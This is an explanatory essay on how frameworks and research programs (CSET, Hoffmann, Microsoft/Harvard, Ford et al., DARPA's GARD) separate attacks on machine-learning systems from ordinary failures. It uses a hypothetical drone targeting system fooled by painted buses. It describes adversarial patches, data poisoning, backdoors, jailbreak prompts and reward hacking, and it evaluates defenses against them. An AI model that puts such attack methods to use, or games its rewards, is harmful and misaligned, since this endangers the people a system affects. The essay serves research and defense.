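CSET later gave attacks a category of their own. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways AI leads to harm. Three are intentional, including attacks on AI systems, and three are unintentional, including AI failures. An earlier list from Microsoft and Harvard also separates intentional from unintentional.

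Hoffmann allows several mechanisms to contribute to one incident. Applied to the school buses, the scheme gives a mixed result:

| Mechanism | Column | Does it apply to the school buses? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Intentional | Partly: Elendil helps select targets, but its makers didn't want strikes on buses |
| AI misuse | Intentional | Probably not: the insurgents weren't Elendil's users |
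| Attacks on AI systems | Intentional | Yes: the insurgents designed the paint to mislead Elendil |
| AI failures | Unintentional | Yes: Elendil labeled school buses as enemy vehicles |
| Failures of human oversight | Unintentional | Yes: analysts acted on false alerts |
| Integration harm | Unintentional | No: this requires a system that works as intended |

The 2025 report therefore reverses part of the 2021 choice. An analyst using it would record the insurgents' attack as intentional and could no longer describe the strikes simply as an accident. But the analyst would also record an AI failure and a failure of oversight, the weaknesses that concerned Arnold and Toner. The two schemes classify different things, since robustness describes what was wrong with Elendil and Hoffmann's categories describe how the harm came about and whether anyone intended it.

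Hoffmann advises developers to assume that attackers will compromise parts of an AI system, and to base important decisions on a combination of readings instead of a single input. This would protect Elendil against paint and would often help with glare too, so it also supports the earlier argument for shared remedies.

The line between attacks and misuse isn't always clear. In a case Hoffmann classifies as misuse, trolls on TikTok repeatedly reported posts by influencers from minority groups so that the automatic moderation system would remove them. Like the insurgents, the trolls supplied false signals to make a system act against innocent people. The difference is that the trolls were users of the system they manipulated.

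Intention can also be unclear. Hoffmann describes it as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard, and assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. The rule is mainly meant for cases where outsiders can't tell what a system's developers wanted. If investigators also applied it to attacks, they would classify harm caused by a skilled attacker who left no evidence as unintentional.

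In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. This doesn't show that attacks on military systems are rare. The database relies on journalism, and most of the attacks it records were experiments that did no real-world harm. The harmful ones were often "jailbreaks", in which users write prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. The attack category also covers only attacks on systems already in use, so it leaves out cases where an adversary corrupts the training data.

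### Other uses of the accident label

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, also warned about military AI accidents in *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022). The commentary attributes them to the fragility of machine learning, which can fail "even with perfect information and ideal operating circumstances". Its examples include self-driving car crashes, biased hiring decisions and a weapon on high alert that mistakes a routine incident for an attack. None of these requires an enemy, so they resemble the brief's glare scenario more than its school bus example. A single commentary can't establish how CNAS or other think tanks generally classify attacks.

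Both think tanks thought the United States and China could cooperate on accidents. Arnold and Toner noted that China faces the same accident risks as other AI powers. This is a practical reason to use the word "accident", since rivals share an interest in avoiding a war triggered by glare. Cooperation would be harder in the case of the school buses, because a list of patterns that fool Elendil would help China's engineers improve their own classifiers but also show its armed forces how to deceive American ones.

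The distinction also affects research funding. The 2021 brief called for more federal funding for AI safety, including work on robustness, and welcomed a law that urged the US National Science Foundation to invest in "trustworthy AI". The foundation later created a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that the program explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded that work through a separate program. A researcher could therefore have applied to the foundation for funding to study how glare misleads a classifier, but would have needed another sponsor to study the painted buses.

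## The Microsoft and Harvard failure list, and experiments on its dividing line

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, listed eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones in separate tables. They called a failure intentional if an active adversary caused it while trying to subvert the system. This distinction would have separated failures caused by paint from those caused by glare, whereas the CSET brief, two years later, counted painted school buses among accidents.

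Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote the list to give programmers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. When Microsoft announced it, the company noted that inconsistent terms had made research on AI failures less useful. Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out an early version with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners. They often saw programmers and lawyers treat machine learning failures as if they were conventional hacking, such as data theft.

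### Eleven attacks and six other failures

Four of the eleven attacks make a model misbehave. An attacker can alter an input, corrupt the training data, send inputs designed to make the model do a different task, or build a misleading physical object, such as eyeglasses that fool a face-recognition system. Four others reveal secrets, including private training data and the workings of the model. The other three exploit how organizations obtain software: a tampered model in a public library, a backdoor that a contractor plants while training the model, and ordinary bugs in supporting programs.

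The six unintentional failures have no attacker. A system that learns by trial and error may earn its reward in a way its makers didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also damage its surroundings while pursuing its goal. Other systems fail because conditions have changed since training, because fog, noise or a tilted camera degrades the image, or because nobody tested them in realistic conditions. The sixth failure is the natural adversarial example, an unaltered picture that a model reliably gets wrong.

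Some of these failures appear in both tables under different names, and others appear in only one.

| What goes wrong | Entry if an adversary did it | Entry if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Noise changes the label of an image | Perturbation attack | Common corruption |
| The model mistakes a real object for something else | Adversarial example in the physical domain | Natural adversarial example |
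| Bad data spoil the training | Poisoning attack | None |
| The system earns its reward in an unwanted way | None | Reward hacking |
| An outsider copies the model | Model stealing | None |

The painted roof from the drone example is a physical adversarial example. The glare is a natural adversarial example if it reliably fools the classifier. Otherwise, it is probably a common corruption.

Siva Kumar and colleagues describe natural adversarial examples as inputs found by "hard negative mining", which means searching for pictures that the model gets wrong. Insurgents could test a copy of the classifier on photographs of local buses, find an unpainted one that it labels "truck", and park that bus where the drone will see it. That would be an attack, even though they altered nothing. The 2019 definition of a physical adversarial example covers this case, since it requires only that a malicious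 party send the input to mislead the system. The NIST vocabulary doesn't, because Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified sample.

The definition of an unintentional failure is less convincing. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe it as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This fits reward hacking, where the system does exactly what its reward encourages, but it fits a misread photograph poorly because the label is wrong. The definition covers that case only if "formally correct" means no more than that the software ran as written.

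### Security properties for attacks, safety for everything else

For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues recorded which of three traditional security properties it compromises. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means only authorized people can modify the system, and availability means authorized people can use it. For all six unintentional failures, they recorded "Safety of the system" instead.

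Paint and glare can therefore produce the same wrong label, but only the paint counts as a loss of integrity. Even the paint fits the 2019 definition poorly, because the painter never modifies the classifier. Siva Kumar and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty when they marked seven of the eleven attacks, including physical adversarial examples, as not violating the traditional technical notion of access or authorization.

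Vassilev and colleagues instead define an integrity violation by its result. The attacker forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce the predictions the attacker wants. This definition fits the painted roof much better. The part about poor performance would also fit the glare, so only the reference to what the attacker wants excludes ordinary errors.

The distinction had practical effects at Microsoft. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the company began requiring engineers who build machine learning systems to prepare a threat model, which states assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Security incident responders also got a standard procedure for classifying weaknesses in models, with severity ratings alongside those for ordinary software flaws. A threat model has no obvious place for causes that involve no attacker, such as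 fog. Microsoft may well have handled these elsewhere, but the 2019 document describes no comparable procedure for unintentional failures.

Institutions also kept working on the attacks for longer. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes how the company worked with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and 11 other organizations in 2020 to turn the security failures into a shared catalog. That catalog became MITRE ATLAS. In 2025, Microsoft again covered safety and security together in its list of failures in AI agents.

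The 2025 edition of NIST's vocabulary still covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues sort them by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The size of the field may be one reason for the narrow scope, since they counted more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024.

But ordinary errors are hard to exclude. Inputs unlike the training data can cause failures with or without an attacker. Because attackers can use them, Vassilev and colleagues list detecting such out-of-distribution inputs as an important challenge in defending models. They also accept that resistance to attack may matter for AI safety, but leave the exact relationship for future work.

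### How an error rate in noise predicts an attack

If attacks and ordinary errors come from the same defect, an engineer should be able to predict one from the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tried this with random noise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They started with a simple classifier for which the prediction is exact.

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. In the simple case, the boundary between "bus" and "truck" is flat, like a wall across a room, and the picture of the bus lies at distance d from it.

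Gaussian noise adds a separate random amount to each of the numbers. The amounts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The length of the whole change is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts, which is usually close to σ√n for n numbers. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the typical length is

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39

Most of this change makes no difference to the label, because it runs parallel to the wall. Only the part that points straight at the wall can push the picture through it. That part is a single random number, and it also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The classifier makes an error when this number exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

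μ = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a value below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If random noise of length 39 causes an error one time in a hundred, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and d is about 0.23. A change slightly longer than 0.23 always causes an error if it is in the right direction. Spread evenly over the picture, such a change would alter each number by about 0.0006, which is smaller than the steps of about 0.004 in which ordinary image files store brightness.

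The number of dimensions explains the attacker's advantage. Ford and colleagues compare noise with σ = 0.1 in two spaces. Its typical length is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a small 32-by-32 picture, but the nearest error is 0.23 away in both. In a large picture, almost all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't lead toward the nearest error, while an attacker can move straight toward it.

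The formula also shows how little the attacker loses when the classifier becomes more reliable. These figures are for the 224-by-224 picture with σ = 0.1:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 | 303 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 65 |

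Cutting the classifier's error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a billion would, for most purposes, end the accidents. But an attacker would need a change only about 2.6 times as large as before, still far too small for a person to notice.

Heavier noise makes the test too strict for engineers to realistically pass. Ford and colleagues calculate that with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. They found that pictures altered by that much still look almost the same as the originals. A tester would need more than a quadrillion noisy pictures to confirm such a low rate directly.

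Noise and attacks can therefore share a cause but require different standards of reliability. The flat classifier's decision boundary is too close to its inputs, so both random noise and an attacker can push an input across it. A safety engineer can stop once errors are rare enough, but a security engineer has to move the boundary farther from the inputs.

### Where the flat boundary stops being a good guide

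Real neural networks have curved boundaries. Ford and colleagues tested how much this matters using networks trained on the standard collections CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand). For each test picture, they measured how much noise produced a 1 percent error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which changes a picture in small steps to increase the model's loss.

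Most of the pictures fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as near as expected given how often the models fail in noise, so explaining them doesn't require any strange property of the boundary.

The prediction can be rough. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet model labeled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues searched for any wrong label, they found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. An error region can be very close to a picture but so thin that random noise almost never lands in it, in which case a noise test would make the model look safer from attack than it is.

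A boundary can also curve away from the clean picture, leaving the nearest error farther off than the formula predicts. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how much this can help. If μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary keeps errors as far from the noisy pictures as possible. However, the inequality doesn't guarantee that an error lies close to the clean picture.

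One clear exception is a model for reading handwritten digits that Ford and colleagues tested. Its makers had successfully hardened it against small changes, but it did worse in noise than an ordinary model. It had apparently learned to turn gray pixels black or white, which erases small changes and also makes the boundary far from flat.

The distances in the formula don't describe the painted roof very well either. They measure the total change in pixel values. An attacker who edits an image file can spread a tiny change over every pixel, but a painter on the ground makes a large change to a few pixels and has to allow for the drone's height and angle. A nearby error is therefore evidence of a weakness, but the insurgents still have to find a way to use it.

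Defenders can use the same mathematics in a method called randomized smoothing, which Vassilev and colleagues consider one of the more promising defenses. A program adds noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. With two categories, if a share μ of all possible noisy copies gets the minority label, no change shorter than −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance at which a flat classifier fails, can reverse the vote. The guarantee covers only small changes to the pixels, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the method lowers accuracy and certifies only some pictures.

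### Pictures that fool a model without any alteration

Many accidents involve a clear picture with no noise. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 such pictures in 200 categories. They downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, used two versions of ResNet-50, a common network, to discard the easy ones, and chose clear pictures from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80.

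The researchers then tested the collection on networks they had not used to select it. One of these, DenseNet-121, labeled about 2 percent of the pictures correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 percent on normal photographs from the same categories. The researchers estimated that the graduate students who checked the collection scored about 90 percent on it.

The networks made these mistakes without any attack, and many came from the background. The networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and dumpsters with garbage trucks, much as the drone's classifier might associate dirt roads with military trucks. They labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

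The pictures fooled every family of networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, including vision transformers, a newer design they added in a later revision. Most attacks that make tiny pixel changes, by contrast, carry over only to models of the same family, according to earlier research by Su and colleagues, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. This is a problem for a list that treats natural adversarial examples purely as a safety matter, because insurgents who don't know which network a drone uses might do better to look for an unpainted bus that fools many networks than to design a pattern that fools one.

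### Whether a remedy for attacks also prevents ordinary errors

Adversarial training is the best-known defense against attacks that make small changes to a picture. Engineers repeatedly attack the model during training and add the altered pictures to the training data with their correct labels. If successful attacks and ordinary errors came from the same defect, this training should reduce both.

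The results are mixed. The table shows the share of pictures that models labeled correctly. The last row comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the other rows come from Ford and colleagues.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with shot noise, a form of graininess | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with the most severe fog | 76.6% | 44.2% |
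| CIFAR-10 with the most severe contrast change | 85.7% | 55.3% |
| Handwritten digits with Gaussian noise | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Natural adversarial examples | 2.2% | 1.7% |

Adversarial training helped greatly with noise and some kinds of blur, as expected from the formula. It also raised average accuracy across a wide range of image corruptions from 76.3 to 80.9 percent. Training on noisy images gave some protection against attacks, though less than adversarial training did.

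In severe fog, however, the hardened model made more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one. The average does not show this because the gains in noise outweigh the losses in fog.

The result for natural adversarial examples shows that adversarial training didn't help, but it is only weak evidence that it did harm. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen the pictures because they fooled ResNet-50, and they ran this comparison on the same type of network, so both scores were bound to be very low. The scores differed by about 37 pictures out of 7,500.

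Larger networks did help. A ResNet-152, which has many more layers than a ResNet-50, got 6.1 percent of the natural examples right instead of 2.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger networks also resisted attacks and common corruptions better. Greater size therefore helps with both the attacks and the accidents on the 2019 list, although 6.1 percent is still a very low score. The best model they tested, a large vision transformer, reached 28.2 percent.

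Testing with ordinary noise can also show that a defense doesn't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that other researchers had already broken. These had seemed to work because they disrupted the calculations attackers use to find errors, but they didn't remove the errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts much earlier. Ford and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a defense also report how it performs on noise, fog and other corruptions, but DARPA's GARD program, which funded research on defenses, excluded noise.

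In one of their experiments, a model labeled 57 percent of very noisy photographs correctly when a program added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10 percent in a public version of the same test, saved as compressed JPEG files. In one example, its answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99 percent confidence, to "submarine". People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The file format caused the drop in accuracy, but an accident investigator who saw only the drop might reasonably suspect tampering.

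### Why ordinary training leaves room for attacks

The geometry shows how small a change an attack needs, but not why training puts the decision boundary there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that models rely on patterns that do predict the right label but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change to the input.

They define a feature as any number computed from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose y is +1 for a truck and −1 for a bus, and f(x) is the value of the feature for picture x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

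E[y·f(x)] > 0

E stands for the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using such a feature, because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss.

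To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that an existing model classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They did this for every picture, choosing each new label at random. Then they trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first model, the new model should have done little better than the 10 percent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. In a harder version, all the altered dogs were labelled "cat", all the altered cats were given some other label, and so on. A model that learned the visible shapes would be wrong nearly every time, but the new model got 43.7 percent right. The tiny changes must therefore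 have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to classify them.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a model with considerable resistance to attack. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the network or the training method.

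The theory also helps explain why an attack built for one model can fool another, since separately trained networks may pick up the same fragile patterns. In a test of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabeled pictures were also fooled most often by attacks built for a different network.

On this account, the attacker exploits what the model successfully learned in ordinary training. The drone classifier learned to rely on ground color in the same way, so the failures caused by glare and by paint could have a common origin, even if glare and paint disturb different clues. This would also explain why adversarial training can fail on natural examples. Such training discourages a model from using fragile patterns, but the model can keep relying on a snowy background, which is a large and stable part of the picture.

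Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to explain every attack. They acknowledge that Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features, and that a new model can't learn anything useful from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) credits the theory with explaining why adversarial examples exist and why they carry over between models, but disputes its conclusion. It also extends the question to models that learn without human labels.

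The experiments suggest that noise errors and attacks with small pixel changes share a cause, and that errors from backgrounds, fog or unusual views are more loosely connected to these attacks. The 2019 list is therefore a fair way to record who caused a failure, but it doesn't help engineers much in deciding what to repair. Its entries for perturbation attacks and common corruptions probably describe the same weakness, at least where the corruption is noise.

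### Models that combine images and text

The networks in these experiments date from about 2015 to 2021, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. Many newer systems are multimodal, processing several kinds of input such as images and text. This might help against both accidents and attacks, since the text or a second sensor could correct a misleading picture.

Vassilev and colleagues reported in 2025 that information from additional kinds of input doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant to attack. An attack on one kind of input can succeed while the others are untouched, and researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several at once. Adversarial training may require too much computation as the number of input combinations grows.

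This qualifies the advice to add a second sensor to protect a system like Elendil, the targeting program in the CSET brief. If a single model combines camera and infrared images, paint that affects only the camera might still determine its output. Two separate systems that must agree before anyone fires would be harder to fool, as long as they don't share a weakness.

Language models have a counterpart to the noise formula. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behavior. Training that makes the behavior rarer without removing it therefore leaves an opening for an attacker. The finding shows only that such a prompt exists. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing, because testing can make the prompt too hard for many attackers to find.

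## DARPA's GARD program

In 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, began a large program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA does no research in house, so it paid universities and companies to defend machine learning models against adversaries. Ford and colleagues published their measurements of both noise and attacks the same year, but GARD covered only attacks.

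Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of GARD's teams under a four-year, multimillion-dollar award. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast interview, Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said it had about 15 partners and that he thought it was the largest project of its kind.

### What DARPA asked for

In its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA described an arms race that defenders were losing, in which researchers would publish a defense against a particular attack and others would soon find a way around it. The most promising defense was adversarial training, which protects a model against any attack whose changes stay below a set size. But engineers have to choose in advance how to measure size. A model trained to withstand a tiny change to every pixel may still fail against a large change to a few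 pixels, such as a sticker.

DARPA set three objectives for GARD: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that work against whole classes of attack, and a way to test which defense works best in a given situation. It refused to fund work that dealt with only one specific attack.

The program was to run for 48 months in three phases. In the first phase, which was to last 12 months, the teams would defend systems with a single sensor, such as one camera. The second phase would take 18 months and add systems with several cameras or microphones. The third, also 18 months, would add systems that combine different kinds of data, such as audio and video, and systems that can collect more data when needed.

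Each test had its own threat model, with some attackers corrupting the training data and others altering the input. DARPA also distinguished between "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the model, "black-box" attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the results, and "blind" attackers, who have neither kind of access. In the CSET brief's scenario, insurgents who stole Elendil's trained weights would be white-box attackers, and those who had only seen it used would be blind attackers. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world.

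A separate team built the testing system, and DARPA barred anyone working on the defenses from joining that team. DARPA also barred the research teams from inventing new attacks, so they had to use published ones. A good result would therefore be weaker evidence that a defense would work against an enemy who invented a new attack.

### A safety challenge that excluded noise

In *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA announced GARD as an answer to an "acute safety challenge". The announcement gave the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign and accelerates through the junction. Hava Siegelmann, who started the program, said that machine learning had to be safe and "incapable of being deceived". DARPA (2021) used the phrase "safety challenge" again.

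Engineers would usually call the altered stop sign a security problem. But the car endangers people at the junction no matter who altered the sign, so DARPA's wording fits the definition of safety as preventing harm to a system's surroundings. By that definition, a car that misses a stop sign in fog is also a safety problem, but GARD did not cover it.

The call for proposals is less clear about whether the program covered naturally occurring perturbations. Early on, DARPA wrote that it wanted systems to be "robust to the perturbations encountered in real-world operation", which would seem to include those caused by fog, glare and a worn lens. But it later listed "general noise robustness for ML models" among the exclusions. The two statements agree only if the real-world perturbations are physical attacks, such as stickers on street signs. DARPA emphasized such attacks elsewhere, but did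 not specify whether it meant only them here.

DARPA said it excluded noise because an attacker can reliably produce an input even when it is so unlikely to occur by chance that engineers can ignore that risk. The flat-boundary calculation supports this.

This is a good reason not to accept good performance on noisy inputs as proof of security, but a weaker reason to leave noise out of the research. Ford and colleagues had shown that a simple noise test could expose defenses that only appeared to work, and such defenses were one of the problems DARPA hoped to solve. GARD teams could still run such a test, but they didn't have to, and they would earn no credit for improving the result.

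DARPA also excluded methods that only detect attacks, because detection does not fully solve the problem, but a team could still use detection as part of a broader defense. The restriction mattered for accidents because a program that recognizes strange inputs could warn a drone's operator about a blazing roof as well as a roof painted by an attacker.

### How DARPA scored the defenses

DARPA compared four measurements of accuracy, meaning the share of inputs that a system handles correctly:

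| Symbol | Is the system under attack? | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| N | No | None |
| P | Yes | None |
| B | Yes | A standard existing defense |
| M | Yes | The new defense |

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the improvement from the new defense with the improvement from the standard one:

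DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly without an attack and 10 under attack. A standard defense raises the number correct under attack to 30, and a new defense raises it to 50. The attack reduced the number of correct labels by 80 and the new defense restored 40, so its DFOM is 40/80, or 0.5. The standard defense restored 20, so the DIBD is 40/20, or 2.

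DARPA's targets for images rose steeply. The last column shows what they would mean for this classifier.

| Phase | DFOM must exceed | DIBD must exceed | Correct answers under attack must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 86 |

A defense that got 50 pictures right would pass the first phase but fail the second. DARPA also wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples, but didn't say whether nine samples in ten had to reach the target or only one in ten.

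For sound and video, the DIBD targets were 10 in the second phase and 100 in the third, which shows how little DARPA expected from existing defenses. A new defense that restores exactly the lost accuracy has a DIBD of (N − P)/(B − P), which is 4 for the example classifier. Such a defense can reach 100 only if the standard defense restores 1 percent of the loss or less.

Neither score measures how well a system prevents accidents. A perfect DFOM of 1 means that M equals N, so the example classifier gets 90 pictures right and 10 wrong under attack, the same as without an attack. A classifier that gets only 60 of 100 pictures right, with or without an attack, also has a DFOM of 1, although it mislabels the other 40.

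Reducing ordinary errors can lower the DFOM. If engineers raise the first classifier's normal accuracy from 90 to 95 and nothing else changes, its DFOM falls from 0.5 to 40/85, or about 0.47. The DIBD stays the same because its formula doesn't include N.

The scores offer some protection against defenses that cause many new accidents. An attacker can always leave a picture alone, so a model's accuracy under a competent attack shouldn't be higher than its accuracy on unaltered pictures. A defended classifier that gets more than 86 pictures right under attack must therefore do at least about as well in ordinary use.

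This protection is weak when the scores are low. With the new defense, the example classifier gets 50 pictures right under attack, but it might get only 60 unaltered pictures right, down from 90. The defense would then have quadrupled ordinary errors without changing either score. DARPA asked for other measurements, including computing requirements and the errors of attack detectors, but it set numerical targets only for DFOM and DIBD.

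In the 2023 interview, Draper accepted that engineers always have to give up "a little bit of accuracy" for robustness. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally serious, the defense that lowers ordinary accuracy from 90 to 60 percent is worthwhile only when attackers have altered more than 43 percent of the pictures. But the mistakes may not be equally serious, because an enemy can use the paint only on the bus or convoy that matters most.

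### The tools and the baseline results

In December 2021, DARPA announced that GARD researchers had released a set of free tools. Armory is a testing system that runs known attacks against a defense under repeatable conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses that began outside GARD. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study physical patches, printed patterns that mislead a model when they appear in a camera's view. Google contributed a collection of defenses with known faults so researchers could practice finding out why a defense fails.

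Armory's developers also published results for object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* covers simulated street scenes and overhead views like a drone's. The main measure is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. In each case below, the attack placed an adversarial patch in the scene, and the detector had no defense.

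| Scene and sensors | Objects missed without attack | Objects missed under attack | Precision score without attack | Precision score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, camera only | 16% | 40% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Street, camera and depth | 3% | 21% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Overhead, camera only | 29% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Overhead, camera and depth | 29% | 56% | 0.66 | 0.14 |

In the overhead scenes, the patches raised the camera-only detector's false detections from about 3 per picture to 56, including dozens of nonexistent vehicles. The detector also missed most of the real objects.

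The overhead detector missed 29 percent of the objects even when nobody attacked it. Draper had said in the interview that AI is "so safe" when it isn't under attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because that remark came in a discussion of trains and self-driving cars, and the detectors in Armory were reference models for research. But the miss rate does show that engineers can't assume good ordinary performance. A defense that completely cancelled the effect of the patch would still leave this detector missing more than a quarter of the objects.

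Depth data, which record how far away each point is, reduced both ordinary errors and the damage from the patch in the street scenes. In the overhead scenes, they made almost no difference to ordinary errors but considerably reduced the damage from the patch, even though the attacker could also tamper with the depth readings. These results give some support to the advice to add a second sensor, but each result comes from only 20 test items, so small differences are weak evidence.

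The standard defenses did poorly. For the overhead detector with depth data, the defense raised the precision score under attack from 0.14 to 0.16. If that score replaces accuracy in DARPA's formulas, the defense restored only about 4 percent of the loss. By the same formulas, a new defense could beat the third-phase DIBD target with a score just above 0.20, but would need more than 0.63 to beat the DFOM target. A report that gave only the DIBD would therefore make a defense that restored little of the loss look successful.

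One defense compressed the camera's pictures as JPEG files to try to erase the attacker's pattern, but it made the overhead detector miss more objects, with or without an attack. The share missed rose from 29 to 43 percent without an attack, and from 40 to 52 percent under a weaker patch attack than the one in the table. Compression also cut false detections by nearly half in both cases. An engineer might still want it if strikes on empty fields were a greater worry than missing a school bus.

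These results describe the defenses that GARD's researchers were trying to outperform. DARPA doesn't appear to have published final DFOM or DIBD scores for the new defenses. Its summary page, *GARD*, lists the tools but gives no scores, and *GARD* (2022), by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), gives none either, so it is unclear whether any team reached 0.95.

With about a year of the program left, Draper said that practice was ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go". Cryptographers can relate a key's length to the security it provides, but researchers had no comparable rule for defended models.

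### Patch defenses in 2025

Later research suggests that researchers still had no general defense against patches after GARD ended. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 published defenses using 13 kinds of attack and 11 detectors. The study used 94,000 newly made test images, whereas APRICOT has 1,011.

Most of the tests used patches that hide people from a detector. Without a defense, average precision under attack was about 31 out of 100. The best defense, NutNet, raised it to 77, though it fell to 56 in the worst combination of attack and detector. Another defense, PAD, did almost as well on average but took about 32 seconds per picture, far too long for a moving drone.

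Despite these large improvements, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defense in mind, could substantially bypass the existing defenses. Draper had expected something like this. He compared the contest to cat and mouse and doubted that anyone would find one perfect defense, so he hoped that a lasting community of researchers would keep releasing new ones.

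Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. The patches became less effective at greater distances and in brighter light, so their success depended partly on conditions the attacker might not control. If a patch fools a drone at dusk but would have failed at noon, both the attacker and the dim light contributed to the error, so an investigator who finds the patch still has to examine the lighting conditions.

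Some of the patches look like ordinary images, such as cartoons or pictures of dogs. An investigator could easily mistake one for an advertisement, like the Springsteen posters that confused the taxis in the CSET brief. Many researchers had tried to detect patches by their unusually sharp, busy textures. Zheng and colleagues found that defenses improved when engineers trained them on a more varied collection of patches, and that texture wasn't the real difficulty with natural-looking ones.

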